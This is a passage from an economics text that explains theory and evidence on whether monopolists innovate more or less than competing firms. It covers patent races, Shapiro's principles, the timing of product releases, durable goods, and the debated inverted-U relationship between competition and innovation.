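| 60 | 0 | 111 | 222 | 178 |
| 59 | 20 | 136 | 251 | 196 |
| 40 | 500 | 678 | 856 | 711 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 1,825 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The incumbent is Arrow's secure monopolist if there is no chance of entry, and is in Gilbert and Newbery's auction if entry is certain. When the chance of entry is 50 percent, the newcomer values each of these inventions more than the incumbent does. The incumbent comes to value the invention that cuts the cost to 40 more than the newcomer does when the chance of entry reaches about 59 percent, but this never happens with the drastic invention. A weak threat of entry therefore speeds a monopolist up, but does not make it value the invention more than an outsider would.

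Gilbert, who co-wrote the paper Reinganum was answering, calls her treatment of uncertainty the more realistic one. Her result extends to some inventions that are not drastic, but when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, he finds plausible cases where the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant. The auction also still describes some contests well. For instance, if a small company has already made the invention and is for sale, the highest bidder is certain to get it.

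Reinganum concluded that persistent monopoly was less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery had suggested. In a 1985 extension with many challengers and a series of drastic inventions, the current leader always invests less than each challenger, which looks a lot like Schumpeter's creative destruction. Customers do not have to wait for the reluctant leader, because the challengers are also working on the next invention. A secure monopolist may be just as reluctant, but it has no challengers to develop the invention instead.

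Firms may also be uncertain whether an idea is any good. Balmaceda (2025), in *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*, models firms that learn this as they work and can try related ideas one after another. If firms learn about the first idea faster than about later ones, their incentive to invest in it is stronger when the ideas are more closely related. A monopolist also benefits from what it learns, so it has this reason to start early even without rivals.

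### Races in which a lead counts

In Reinganum's model, a laboratory that has worked on a problem for ten years has the same chance of solving it tomorrow as one that started this morning with the same budget. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which firms benefit from accumulated experience. If a firm is sure to succeed once it has done enough research, even a small lead can be decisive, because a follower that knows it cannot catch up drops out to save money.

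The leader then has little reason to hurry. Gilbert compares it to the boat in front in a sailing race, which needs no extra sail as long as it can block the wind of the boats behind. More competitors do not change the leader's pace if they start far enough back. So a threatened monopolist may behave like a secure one when its nearest challenger is far behind, even if no law prevents entry.

Followers stay in the race when they have some hope of overtaking the leader. They can have that hope when luck plays a part, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert discusses, a leader may cut its spending and rely on what it already knows while the follower works harder. The results depend heavily on how experience turns into discoveries, which is hard to observe from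 outside.

### Shapiro's three principles

Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and that three principles cover most of what matters in both.

- *Contestability* is the extent to which a firm can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better.
- *Appropriability* is the share of an invention's benefits that the inventor keeps, which falls when others can copy it.
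- *Synergies* come from combining things that are more useful together, such as one drug company's research and another's experience with clinical trials.

Contestability and appropriability affect a firm's reasons to innovate, and synergies affect its ability.

He puts the incentive into a short formula. Write X for the number of units a firm sells and M for its margin on each, with X₀ and M₀ for what it would have without innovating. The gain from innovating is then

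X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX,

where Δ means the change that innovation brings. The secure monopolist sells 20 units at a margin of 20 if it does nothing, and 30 units at a margin of 30 if it cuts its cost to 40. Its gain is 200 + 200 + 100 = 500. The threatened monopolist also ends up with 30 units at a margin of 30. But if it does nothing and the newcomer gets the invention, it will sell only 6.7 units at a margin of 6.7, so its gain is about 156 + 156 + 544 = 856. The two firms have the same customers and the same new method. The difference is that more than three-quarters of the threatened firm's eventual sales depend on innovating, compared with a third of the secure firm's.

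The secure monopolist does better on appropriability, because no rival can copy its method. In this example it keeps 500 of the 750 that the cheaper method adds to profits and buyers' benefits combined. The threatened firm may contribute less than its figures suggest. Shapiro points out that when others would have made the same invention independently, an inventor contributes only the value of having it earlier. If the newcomer would have had the method on the same day, the incumbent's victory adds 39 to the combined benefit of firms and buyers, and buyers lose about 106 because the price is 70 instead of 67. The incumbent was willing to pay 856 to win, so its haste mostly protects its own profit.

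Synergies depend on what a firm combines, not on whether it is secure. Schumpeter's point about superior methods concerns synergies, and such methods could in principle outweigh a weak incentive. Shapiro notes, however, that several firms will try a wider range of approaches than one firm. Intel, for example, found it very difficult to develop two rival processor designs at the same time.

Whinston describes a simulation by Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire that comes close to the case of a secure monopolist. On average, three or four firms are active in an industry and invest in improving their products. When all of them merge, along with every potential entrant, innovation falls sharply. Industry profit rises from 70 to 218, and the benefit to consumers falls from 301 to 115. In this model, one firm's improvements only hurt the others, which makes a merger look especially bad for innovation.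 Where each invention makes the next one possible, a single owner would profit from both and might invest more.

A threatened monopolist can also try to protect itself, for instance by signing customers to exclusive contracts. Schumpeter would say that such protection raises the reward for innovation, since every newcomer hopes to become the protected incumbent. Whinston and Ilya Segal modelled this and found that the contracts slow innovation under fairly general conditions. A newcomer has fewer customers to sell to when it arrives, and benefits from the protection only after it has displaced the incumbent.

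Shapiro applies his principles to the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger in 2004. The commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, relied on the absence of any general causal relationship between competition and innovation, but Shapiro thinks the merger could be judged without one. Whichever company finished first would have had the market to itself, and the other could still have taken sales with a sufficiently better treatment. The merger removed both reasons to hurry, so he would have presumed harm unless the companies could show that combining made them better at the research or let them keep more of its rewards.

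## When a firm releases what it has already built

The models in the last two sections cover only the period until someone has the invention. The owner must then decide when to start selling it, and a monopolist may choose a different date from a competing firm even if both finished the work on the same day. A company with a working engine could start selling it next month, or spend that month looking for faults and training repair staff.

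It should release the engine once the profit it would lose by waiting another month exceeds what the month would save. Write π₁ for monthly profit with the new product on sale, π₀ for monthly profit without it, and S for the saving. The rule is to release when

π₁ − π₀ > S.

S covers everything that gets cheaper or safer with time, including production, repairs and compensation for accidents. If launching costs K, a month's delay saves the interest on K plus any fall in K during that month. The firm only needs to look one month ahead as long as each further month of delay saves less than the one before, which is likely if testers find the worst faults first.

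### Business stealing

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a month from the old version of a product and would earn 110 from a new one. In another market, two rivals earn 50 each from the old version. If only one of them releases the new version, it earns 70 and the other earns 35. If both release it, each earns 55.

Waiting a month costs the monopolist 10. It costs each rival 20 whatever the other does, because releasing raises a firm's earnings from 50 to 70 if the other waits and from 35 to 55 if the other releases. If a month of testing would save a releasing firm 15 in repairs and refunds, the monopolist waits and both rivals release. Each rival then keeps 40 after paying for the faults, less than the 50 it would have earned if both had waited.

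When one rival releases alone, it gains 20 and the other loses 15, so their combined profit rises by 5. The remaining 15 of its gain is *business stealing*, the part of a firm's gain from a new product that comes out of its rivals' sales. A monopolist has no rivals to take sales from. The new version adds 10 to total profit in each market, so business stealing explains the whole difference in timing here.

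Without business stealing, each rival would gain only 5 from its own release, half as much as the monopolist, so the rivals release sooner only if business stealing is worth more than 5 to each of them. It may be worth less if customers rarely switch suppliers, for example because moving their data is inconvenient. Economists have recently fitted release games of this kind to data on AI models.

Monopoly also makes no difference if waiting saves less than 10, when everyone releases, or more than 20, when everyone waits. The faster the saving shrinks, the less extra time the monopolist waits. If the first month of testing saves 32 and each later month saves 5 less than the one before, the rivals release after three months and the monopolist after five. If each later month saves 15 less, the rivals release after one month and the monopolist after two.

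Now suppose this monopolist is no longer secure, because another company is working on a similar product and would take away profits worth 300 in total if it got established first. If each month of waiting raises the chance of that by 2 percentage points, waiting costs the monopolist another 6 a month. That brings the monthly cost of waiting to 16, just enough to make the monopolist release.

Neither the monopolist nor the rivals consider the effects on anyone else. If customers would gain an extra 10 a month from the new version, beyond what they pay, a month's delay costs 20 in total, and the monopolist waits too long. If the faults would injure bystanders who cannot claim compensation, the rivals may release too early, which matters far more if a release could cause a catastrophe.

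### Firms that watch each other

Economists first analyzed this kind of timing for firms adopting new production methods. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two identical firms that learn of a method that would cut their costs. If they wait, they lose profit but can install the method more cheaply, so they face the same trade-off as a firm deciding when to release a finished product.

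Reinganum's firms choose their release dates at the outset and stick to them. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) gives two main conditions for such firms to choose different dates: one firm's adoption hurts the other, and the first to adopt gains more than the second. In the monthly example both gain 20, so they release together. If a lone releaser earned 75 instead of 70, the first would gain 25 and the second still 20. If waiting saved 32 in the first month and 5 less each month after that, one firm would release after two months and the other after three. In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981), release dates still differ even with infinitely many identical firms that all know what the method is worth. A late release therefore doesn't show that a firm is badly run or short of information.

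The firm that goes first earns more, so its rival has a reason to go before it. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can change their plans as they watch each other. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2014) illustrates the result with an example from Jean Tirole's textbook, which fits the market in Arrow's example. Two firms compete on price, and an unpatented method would cut their cost from 60 to 40. The first to install it can supply the whole market at just under 60 and gains 800, the same as Arrow's inventor, which is equivalent to 80 a year forever at an interest rate of 10 percent. The second firm never installs it, because price competition between two firms with the same costs would leave it with no profit.

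Suppose installation costs 1,600 today and the cost halves every three years. A firm sure of being first would wait about eight years, until another year's delay saved it less than 80. But its rival could install the method slightly earlier and take the market, so the first firm would have to plan for an even earlier date. The planned date keeps moving earlier until it reaches year three, when installation costs 800 and the winner only breaks even.

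| Who decides | Yearly gain from the method | Years until adoption | Installation cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 50 | 10.2 | 151 |
| Firm sure of being first | 80 | 8.2 | 242 |
| Planner who sells at cost | 100 | 7.2 | 302 |
| Two firms that can preempt each other | 80 | 3.0 | 800 |

The competing firms adopt seven years before the monopolist, but nobody benefits from the earlier adoption. The price stays at 60, and the cost of installing the method uses up the whole gain. Buyers still pay less than they would under the monopolist, which charges 80 before adopting and 70 afterwards, but only because the firms compete on price, as they did before the method existed. The committee calls this an extreme result that reflects special assumptions. One is that each firm knows what the other can do. Hoppe cites a 1992 paper by Hendricks in which uncertainty about a rival's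 abilities delays the first adoption and lets the leader keep some of its gain.

Watching each other can also slow firms down. Fudenberg and Tirole find that both firms may adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. Fudenberg (2015) explains in *Tirole's Industrial Regulation and Organization Legacy in Economics* that each firm would like to move earlier but knows the other would immediately follow. In the monthly example, suppose a rival can respond within ten days. A firm that releases first earns 70 for a third of the month and 55 for the rest, an average of 60. It gains 10 by releasing early, less than the 15 it saves by waiting, so both may wait. Both may also release at once, because a firm that expects its rival to release will want to release too.

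If each firm could respond instantly to the other's release, releasing would gain it only 5 a month. With savings that start at 32 and fall by 5 a month, the two rivals could then wait six months, one month longer than the monopolist. They wait longer because each must pay for its own launch, while the monopolist pays for only one. Many models represent monopoly with a *joint-profit benchmark*, which is what the firms would do if they acted as one to maximise their combined profit. Where competing firms duplicate each other's costs, this benchmark can exaggerate how long a real monopolist would wait.

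It is sometimes better to launch second, because the first firm to launch an unfamiliar product shows the others whether it works. In a model Hoppe describes, firms race when success is likely, but when it is unlikely each would prefer the other to launch first. In another model, firms also gather their own information, and a firm with one rival may require better odds before launching than a monopolist would. This can happen even in markets that favour the first firm to launch, because the firm with a rival may have less profit to lose by waiting.

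Releasing second can also be more profitable when products improve during the wait. The first firm has the market to itself for a while, and the second then enters with a better product. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube found that firms race to be first if improving the product takes time but little money, but prefer to be second if it requires enough spending on research.

Some evidence suggests that going first is less rewarding than it looks. In a study of 50 markets by Golder and Tellis, which Hoppe cites, almost half of the pioneering firms failed, and later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had left out many failed pioneers, which made being first look safer than it was. But the firms in the study chose when to enter, so we can't infer from it how a particular pioneer would have done if it had waited.

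### Products that last

A monopolist that sells washing machines in a sense competes with its own past sales, because those customers already own a machine. The classic treatment is *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972). Suppose one buyer would pay 100 and another would pay 60. The monopolist wants to charge the first buyer 100 and then cut the price for the second. If the first buyer expects the cut, she waits for it, and the monopolist ends up charging both close to 60. Renting avoids this because the firm keeps the machines, so a later price cut would reduce its income from all of them.

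*Product Innovation by a Durable-Good Monopoly* (Fishman and Rob, 2000) finds that a monopolist selling durable goods introduces new models more slowly than would be best for society, because it can't charge for the full value of each improvement. This is true even though, once everyone owns the product, the monopolist needs better models to give past customers a reason to buy again.

Suppose a new model is worth an extra 10 a year to each customer, and another model will follow in two years. Later models build on this one, so the improvement lasts forever and is worth 100 at an interest rate of 10 percent. A customer who owns the old model will pay only about 18 for the new one, the value of having the improvement for two years. When the next model arrives, she will already own this improvement and will pay only for what is new. A firm that rents out its models can raise the rent by 10 a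 year and keep it there, because a customer who stops paying has no old model to fall back on.

*Product Durability and Innovations* (Fishman and Rob, 1997) extends the analysis to two firms. The table applies the paper's set-up to a steadily advancing technology, where a new model is worth 10 a year more for each year since the last one. Launching a model costs 100 per customer. The figure for the monopolist that sells comes from applying the same pricing rule to a firm that chooses its own launch dates.

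| Years between new models | Products sold | Products rented |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Two competing firms | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The best interval for society is also 4.8 years, because a monopolist that rents collects the whole benefit of each improvement and so has the right incentive. The monopolist is slower than the competing firms in both columns, but the competing firms are too fast. When they rent, they introduce a model every year, and each model adds exactly as much value as it costs to launch.

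In the two-firm equilibrium, one firm introduces every model, but the other would step in if the first slowed down. Hoppe describes a similar result by Riordan and Salant, in which one of two firms that compete on price makes every adoption. A market with only one visible innovator can therefore move at a competitive pace, as long as another firm could take over. Fishman and Rob assume that either firm can always build the latest technology, however long ago it last released anything. This is a strong assumption, since a company that has sold nothing for years may have lost its engineers.

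A subscription resembles renting, so a monopolist that charges by subscription should release improvements sooner than one that sells outright, provided it can raise the price as the product improves. If contracts or customers' habits fix the price, a better version earns nothing extra from subscribers who would have stayed anyway. The monopolist then gains only from new subscribers and from customers it would otherwise have lost, so it may well release improvements more slowly than a firm that has to sell each version separately.

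Fishman and Rob's monopolist can also reach the best pace while selling its products if it makes them wear out sooner or gives discounts to repeat customers. In their model, shortening a product's life makes customers willing to pay more for the next version, so the firm has more reason to develop one.

Some monopolists release new versions too often. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *The neo-Luddite's lament*, study software whose new version can open the old version's files, but not the reverse. Each upgrade makes the old version less useful to everyone still using it. The monopolist may then sell more upgrades than is best for society, and sometimes more than is best for its own profits. In *Innovation and the Durable Goods Monopolist*, once most potential customers own the current version of a program, the seller is tempted to release another, although it would have earned more overall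 if it could have promised not to. The paper proposes a warranty that gives buyers the new version free. Both papers weaken any general claim that monopolists release slowly, but they don't show that a monopolist would release faster than competing firms, because they compare its pace with an ideal one.

### Inventions that stay on the shelf

A secure monopolist whose customers buy again each month would never gain by shelving a better product if releasing it cost nothing. It could keep selling the old version and price the new one so high that nobody bought it, which would leave its profit unchanged. It would choose a different price only if that earned it more.

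The simplest cost is that of the launch. Suppose the new version from the monthly example needs a factory that costs 800 and will have a market for five years. Ignoring interest, the monopolist would gain 10 a month, or 600 in total, so it doesn't build the factory. Each of the two rivals would gain 20 a month, or 1,200 in total, so both build one. Together they spend 1,600 to raise their combined profit by 600. Whether this is better for society than shelving the invention depends on how much customers gain from the new version beyond what they pay.

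A monopolist may release a shelved invention as soon as a competitor appears. If a newcomer's entry turned the monopoly into the two-firm market, failing to release the invention would cost the monopolist 20 a month instead of 10, and the factory would become worth building. An outsider might then see a burst of new products and conclude that competition had made the firm more inventive, although the firm had finished the work years earlier.

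Firms are often suspected of shelving inventions that would make their products last longer. EconPort (2006) notes that some economists have argued that monopolists prefer less durable goods, such as light bulbs that burn out quickly. Suppose a household uses two 1,000-hour bulbs a year. Each costs 1 to make and sells for 3, so the maker earns 4 a year. It then invents a 2,000-hour bulb that costs 1.20 to make. If customers believe the new bulb will last, they will pay 6 for it, and the maker earns 4.80. It has no reason to hide the invention, because customers are paying for light and it can now supply light more cheaply. But if customers doubt the claim and will pay only 4, the new bulb would earn the maker just 2.80, so it keeps selling the old one. A newcomer would sell the long-life bulb at 4, since it has no sales of short-lived bulbs to lose.

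A firm may also hold an invention back because using it would teach others how to copy it. *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations* (Mookherjee and Ray, 1991) models a dominant firm that can adopt a series of cost-cutting methods. Smaller competitors gradually learn whichever method it adopted last. The dominant firm spaces out its adoptions, so periods of innovation alternate with periods in which the others catch up. Faster copying can speed up or slow down adoption, because it erodes the firm's current advantage sooner, which gives it a reason to bring out the next method, but also shortens the time for which that method will be profitable.

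When a firm shelves a patent that serves only to keep a newcomer out, customers lose the competition that the newcomer would have brought, though they don't lose an improvement. In the earlier example of such a patent, the price stays at 80, whereas two competing firms would have charged about 73.

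## The inverted U: what comparisons across industries show

In theory, a monopolist has some reasons to innovate faster than competing firms and others to innovate more slowly, so economists have looked for an answer in data from many industries. Early statistical studies, inspired by Schumpeter, mostly found less innovation where competition was stronger. By the 1990s, better data suggested the opposite. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, describe their work with Richard Blundell on British companies, which used expert surveys of more than 4,000 important innovations. Industries that opened up to imports or became less concentrated went on to innovate more. Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more than the others, and an innovation raised their stock market value by more. The economists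 attribute this to the preemption motive.

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) proposed that innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger. Neither the model nor the data extend as far as monopoly, which would presumably lie at the far left of the curve, where innovation is low. The curve therefore doesn't show whether monopolists innovate less than competing firms.

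### Level and unlevel industries

Every industry in the model has two firms that make the same product. Suppose customers spend 100 a year on it whatever the price, and each innovation cuts a firm's unit cost by a quarter. In an *unlevel* industry, one firm is one innovation ahead. It charges just under the other firm's cost, makes all the sales and earns 25 a year, while the laggard earns nothing. In a *level* industry, both firms have the same cost. They earn nothing if they compete fully on price, and 12.5 each if they collude perfectly and split the 25 that a leader would earn. More competition in this model means less collusion between level firms.

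A level firm that innovates becomes the leader and earns 25, a gain of 12.5 if the two firms were colluding perfectly and 25 if they were competing fully. Level firms therefore do more research when competition is stronger. This is called the *escape-competition effect*.

A laggard that innovates only catches up with the leader. Its profit rises from zero to 12.5 if level firms collude but stays at zero if they compete, in which case its only reward is the chance to move ahead later. So laggards do less research when competition is stronger. This is the *discouragement effect*, which Aghion and his co-authors call Schumpeterian. The leader does no research because another innovation would leave its lead at one step. The model assumes that whenever the leader finds a new method, the laggard immediately learns the old one.

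Stronger competition thus speeds up research in level industries and slows it down in unlevel ones. It also changes how long industries spend in each state, and this produces the inverted U. Write π for the leader's profit as a share of sales (here 0.25) and *h* for the rate at which a laggard copies the leader without doing research (say 0.2 a year). Competition, Δ, runs from 0.5 with perfect collusion to 1 with none. If research costs rise with the square of a firm's success rate and interest is ignored, each level firm succeeds at the rate

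n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and a laggard catches up, by research or copying, at the rate √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − n₀. The table applies these formulas to the example.

| Level firms | Each earns | Months until one moves ahead | Months until the laggard catches up | Innovations a year per 100 industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collude perfectly | 12.5 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 55.5 |
| Collude partly | 7.5 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
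| Compete fully | 0 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 55.4 |

An industry goes through a cycle of two innovations, in which one firm moves ahead and then the other catches up. Some competition shortens the cycle because it speeds up firms that are level more than it slows down laggards. With full competition, the cycle gets longer again because laggards have little incentive to catch up, so industries spend most of their time with one firm behind.

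In this example, innovation rises and falls by only about 2 percent. The inverted U also depends on how easily laggards copy. If the copying rate were below about 0.10 a year, innovation would only fall as competition increased, and if it were above about 0.33, innovation would only rise. Whenever the formulas give an inverted U, innovation at either end is less than 10 percent below the peak.

The left end of the curve represents two colluding firms, not a monopoly. They agree on prices but still compete in research, and each can gain 12.5 by moving ahead, all of it by taking business from the other. A single owner of both firms would earn 25 whether they were level or not, so it would have no reason to do any research. On these figures, merging the colluding firms would cut innovation from 55.5 to zero. This extreme result comes from assuming that customers spend a fixed amount, whereas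 Arrow's monopolist does gain from cutting its costs. Still, firms that collude on price can have much stronger reasons to innovate than a single firm in their place.

### British industries from 1973 to 1994

Aghion and his co-authors looked for an inverted U in data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. They included every company whose name began with a letter from A to L, plus all the others that did a lot of research. They grouped the companies into 17 broad industries and followed them from 1973 to 1994, which gave 354 observations of one industry in one year.

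The paper measures innovation by the average number of patents per firm at the US patent office, with more weight on patents that later patents cite. It measures competition as one minus the Lerner index, which it calculates as operating profit, less an estimated cost of capital, as a share of sales. A score of 0.95 means that firms in the industry kept an average of 5 pence of each pound of sales as profit after deducting that cost.

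Some industries patent far more than others for reasons unrelated to competition, so the preferred estimate adjusts for each industry's normal level of patenting and for changes common to every industry in a given year. It measures whether an industry patented more or less than usual when its margins were high. The result therefore comes mainly from comparing each industry with itself at different times, although people often describe it as a comparison between competitive and uncompetitive industries.

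The estimated coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.947, close to the median industry. They imply that firms with an average margin of 13 percent, the highest in the data, would produce about 30 percent as many patents as at the peak, and firms with a margin of 1 percent about 69 percent as many. These differences are far larger than the model can generate, so the model may explain why patenting falls on either side of the peak but not why it falls so much.

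Because innovation can also raise margins, the study uses policies that changed competition in some industries but not others. These include the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European single market programme, and remedies Britain's competition authority imposed on industries such as brewing and razor blades. The peak moves only slightly, to about 0.94. This method works if the policies affected patenting only by changing competition. That is doubtful for privatization, which also gave firms new owners and often new goals. The estimate also relies on other variables, such as imports and productivity in the same industries in France and the United States.

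The study tests two further predictions of the model. If competition pushes level firms to pull ahead and discourages laggards, firms in more competitive industries should be further apart. They were, judging by how far each firm's productivity fell below that of its industry's best firm. The hump should also be higher and steeper where firms are close together, and it was. These results are more informative than the hump alone, because few other explanations would predict all three. The curve keeps its shape with five-year averages instead of annual figures. It also keeps its shape with research spending instead of patents, but that sample is much smaller and the estimates are not statistically significant.

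### How close the data come to a monopoly

The competition scores run from 0.87 to 0.99. The lowest is for office and computing machinery in 1973, when the average margin was 13 percent, and the highest is for motor vehicles in 1982, when it was less than 1 percent. The monopolist in Arrow's example has a margin of 25 percent, which would give it a score of 0.75. The British curve was fitted to margins of 13 percent or less, so it can't reliably predict patenting at 25 percent. If we extended it that far, it would predict one patent for every 2,800 at the peak.

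A high score wouldn't rule out a monopoly, though, because the measure averages the margins of all the listed firms in a broad industry. A company with the only drug for some disease may earn a 60 percent margin on it, but the average would combine that company with makers of paint and fertilizer. A monopolist may also earn low profits because its managers let costs rise, and the measure would then count it as highly competitive. The study may therefore include some monopolists, but its measure can't identify them.

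The rising part of the curve suggests that firms with a moderate amount of market power patented more when they lost some of it, which is useful for judging many mergers. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist at the European Union's competition authority, who argues that the most controversial mergers usually take place in markets that are already less competitive. Such markets would be on the rising part of the curve, where a further loss of competition reduces innovation. The argument seems reasonable for a merger that leaves three firms instead of four, but applying it to a merger that leaves only one means assuming that the curve continues in the same direction well beyond the data.

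### Gelman's reanalysis

After the 2025 Nobel prize, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* that the 2005 study had fitted a quadratic curve, which can turn downward even when the data only level off. One of his readers illustrated this with the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100, which never stop rising, although a quadratic fitted to them peaks at about 82 and then falls.

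Gelman then obtained the data and tried several other methods in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). Without separate levels for each industry, he found no clear curve. Once he allowed for the wide spread of the patent counts, the estimated curvature was smaller than its standard error. With separate levels, the curve was much clearer. He also replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which allowed for innovation levelling off without falling. The right-hand line sloped downward in all 4,000 simulated fits. The inverted U was therefore not an artefact of the quadratic, although he had expected it to be one.

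His remaining doubts are harder to answer. He explains in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* that the result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Each industry contributes at most 22 observations, too few to estimate its own curve reliably, and he thinks nobody who tried to do so would find an inverted U. Few observations lie at the most competitive end, so the curve's fall there depends on patenting in just a couple of industries. An earlier version, *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), adds that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patents.

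Aghion and his co-authors looked at the four most innovative industries separately and reported that each showed part or all of an inverted U. This is weak support for a common shape, because a line that only rises or only falls also counts as part of an inverted U.

Gelman was also baffled by some of the data, especially the number of patents in furniture. He probably used the wrong industry names. He took them from lists he found online, which match the American classification. In the British classification of 1980, the code he read as furniture stands for chemicals, an industry likely to produce many patents. The original study mentions motor vehicles among its industries, and these have their own code on the British list but not on his. Correcting the names wouldn't change his estimates, but it removes one reason to distrust the data.

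He has a better reason to be cautious about patents as a measure of innovation. An industry may start patenting more without inventing more, because its lawyers advise it to or because courts become friendlier to patent holders. Such changes are especially likely to distort a study that follows each industry over time.

### Other countries, other shapes

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which the United States set up in 1982 to hear patent cases, may have had this effect. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the 2005 estimates and found a break at about that time. Before 1982, more competition went with more innovation, and afterwards there was no relationship. The British study counts patents at the American patent office, so an American court could well affect its results. Fitting one curve to both periods may produce an inverted U that appears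 in neither period alone.

Data from other countries have not settled whether the relationship is an inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied listed manufacturing firms in the United States and found that innovation declined mildly as competition increased. He used exchange-rate movements to isolate changes in competition, since a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper for reasons largely unrelated to any one industry's research. He suggests that British firms were more evenly matched than American ones, which made the escape-competition effect stronger in Britain.

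Two years earlier, however, a draft of Hashmi's paper had reported the opposite, a positive relationship in American data. The draft used several measures of foreign competition instead of exchange rates, which may account for the different result, although other parts of the analysis may have changed too. Its explanation was also the reverse of the published one, with American firms described as the more evenly matched, although the average gap between firms and their industry's leader was the same in both countries. Since the model can explain either result after the fact, the published result gives it little support.

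The draft is useful for its description of the data, which cover 7,789 firms in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001. The average competition score is 0.76, meaning a margin of 24 percent, compared with 5 percent in Britain. The American scores also vary about five times as much. Such a large gap suggests that weaker competition in America is not the only cause and that the two studies also count costs differently. The American margins reach the level of Arrow's monopolist, but the sample averages 67 firms per industry, so the data describe markets with many sellers and high margins.

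Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing over more than two decades. They found faster technological progress, measured by either patents or productivity growth, in more competitive industries. Economists have therefore reported both positive and negative relationships between competition and innovation for the same country in overlapping periods. A single estimate deserves little confidence because the answer depends so much on how researchers measure competition and separate cause from effect.

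The theory is just as sensitive to small changes. In his doctoral thesis, Correa (2011) altered the 2005 model so that a firm that has just innovated is briefly more likely to do so again. Catching up then also gives a laggard a better chance of moving ahead, so laggards try harder to innovate, firms are level more of the time, and the escape-competition effect dominates. In his simulations, innovation rises with competition throughout, even with a copying rate so low that the original model predicts only a fall. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a similar change by Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis (2017), in whose model laggards that fail to innovate may go out of business and so have a reason to try harder when competition increases. The three economists found a positive relationship between competition and innovation in Spanish data.

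Griffith and Van Reenen list studies that support the inverted U from France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland. They also list studies that cast doubt on it, including Yagi and Managi's work on Japan and a Swedish study by Tingvall and Poldahl, who found the curve when they measured competition by concentration but not by profit margins. They conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", though some readers may discount this because Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study. But they also conclude that the average relationship is more often positive than negative, which fits most of the evidence. The main exception is Hashmi's published result.

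### Imports from China

China's growth as an exporter offers a better test of cause and effect. Within a few years, it exposed some industries in rich countries to much stronger competition and barely affected others. Which industries were exposed had little to do with how inventive they were.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. To separate the effect of imports from other changes, they used the removal of quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They found that the firms most exposed to Chinese imports patented more, used more information technology and became more productive. Imports from other rich countries had no significant effect. Hashmi's draft also cites work by Gorodnichenko and colleagues on more than 11,500 firms in 27 emerging markets,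 where pressure from foreign competitors stimulated innovation.

David Autor and co-authors (2020) reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. They matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them and found that patenting fell in industries that faced more Chinese imports. Sales, profits and research spending at the affected firms also fell. Patenting declined more at firms that were already less profitable and less productive, which is consistent with the discouragement effect.

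Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) reworked the European data and disputed the finding that Chinese competition had increased patenting. If they are right, there may be little difference between the two continents to explain, at least for patents. The American result has a weakness too, because patenting was already growing at different rates in different industries before the imports arrived, and Autor and his co-authors had to adjust for these trends.

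Both results could still be right, because imports can affect the reward for innovation in opposite ways. Suppose that before imports arrive, a firm sells 40 units at 80 each, and each unit costs 60 to make. A new method that cuts the unit cost by 20 would be worth 800 to the firm.

- If the firm will lose half its customers whatever it does, it will save 20 on only 20 units, and the method is worth 400.
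- If it will lose those customers only if it fails to innovate, it will earn 1,600 with the method and 400 without it. The method is then worth 1,200.

In Shapiro's terms, sales would have been contestable for a European firm that could escape Chinese competition by moving to better products, but not for an American firm that had no hope of matching Chinese costs. Nobody has shown that this is what separates the two sets of firms, but it fits the finding that weaker American firms cut their patenting most.

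Either way, these studies are better evidence of the effect of added competition than of the effect of monopoly. Most of the affected firms already had domestic rivals before the imports arrived. The new competitors also tended to win customers by charging less for familiar goods, whereas the main threat to a frontier laboratory is that a rival will be first with something new. A fall in patenting after a surge in cheap imports therefore doesn't imply that a firm would invent more if it had no rivals.

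### Cartels

Cartels come closer to monopoly than anything in the British data, since their members agree to stop competing on price. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study by Hyo Kang (2020) of all the cartels that US authorities prosecuted. The firms innovated more while the cartels operated than after the authorities suppressed them, which Kang attributes to the firms having more profit to pay for research. This finding supports Schumpeter's claim that profits earned before an invention help to finance it, and counts against the view that firms always innovate more when they compete harder.

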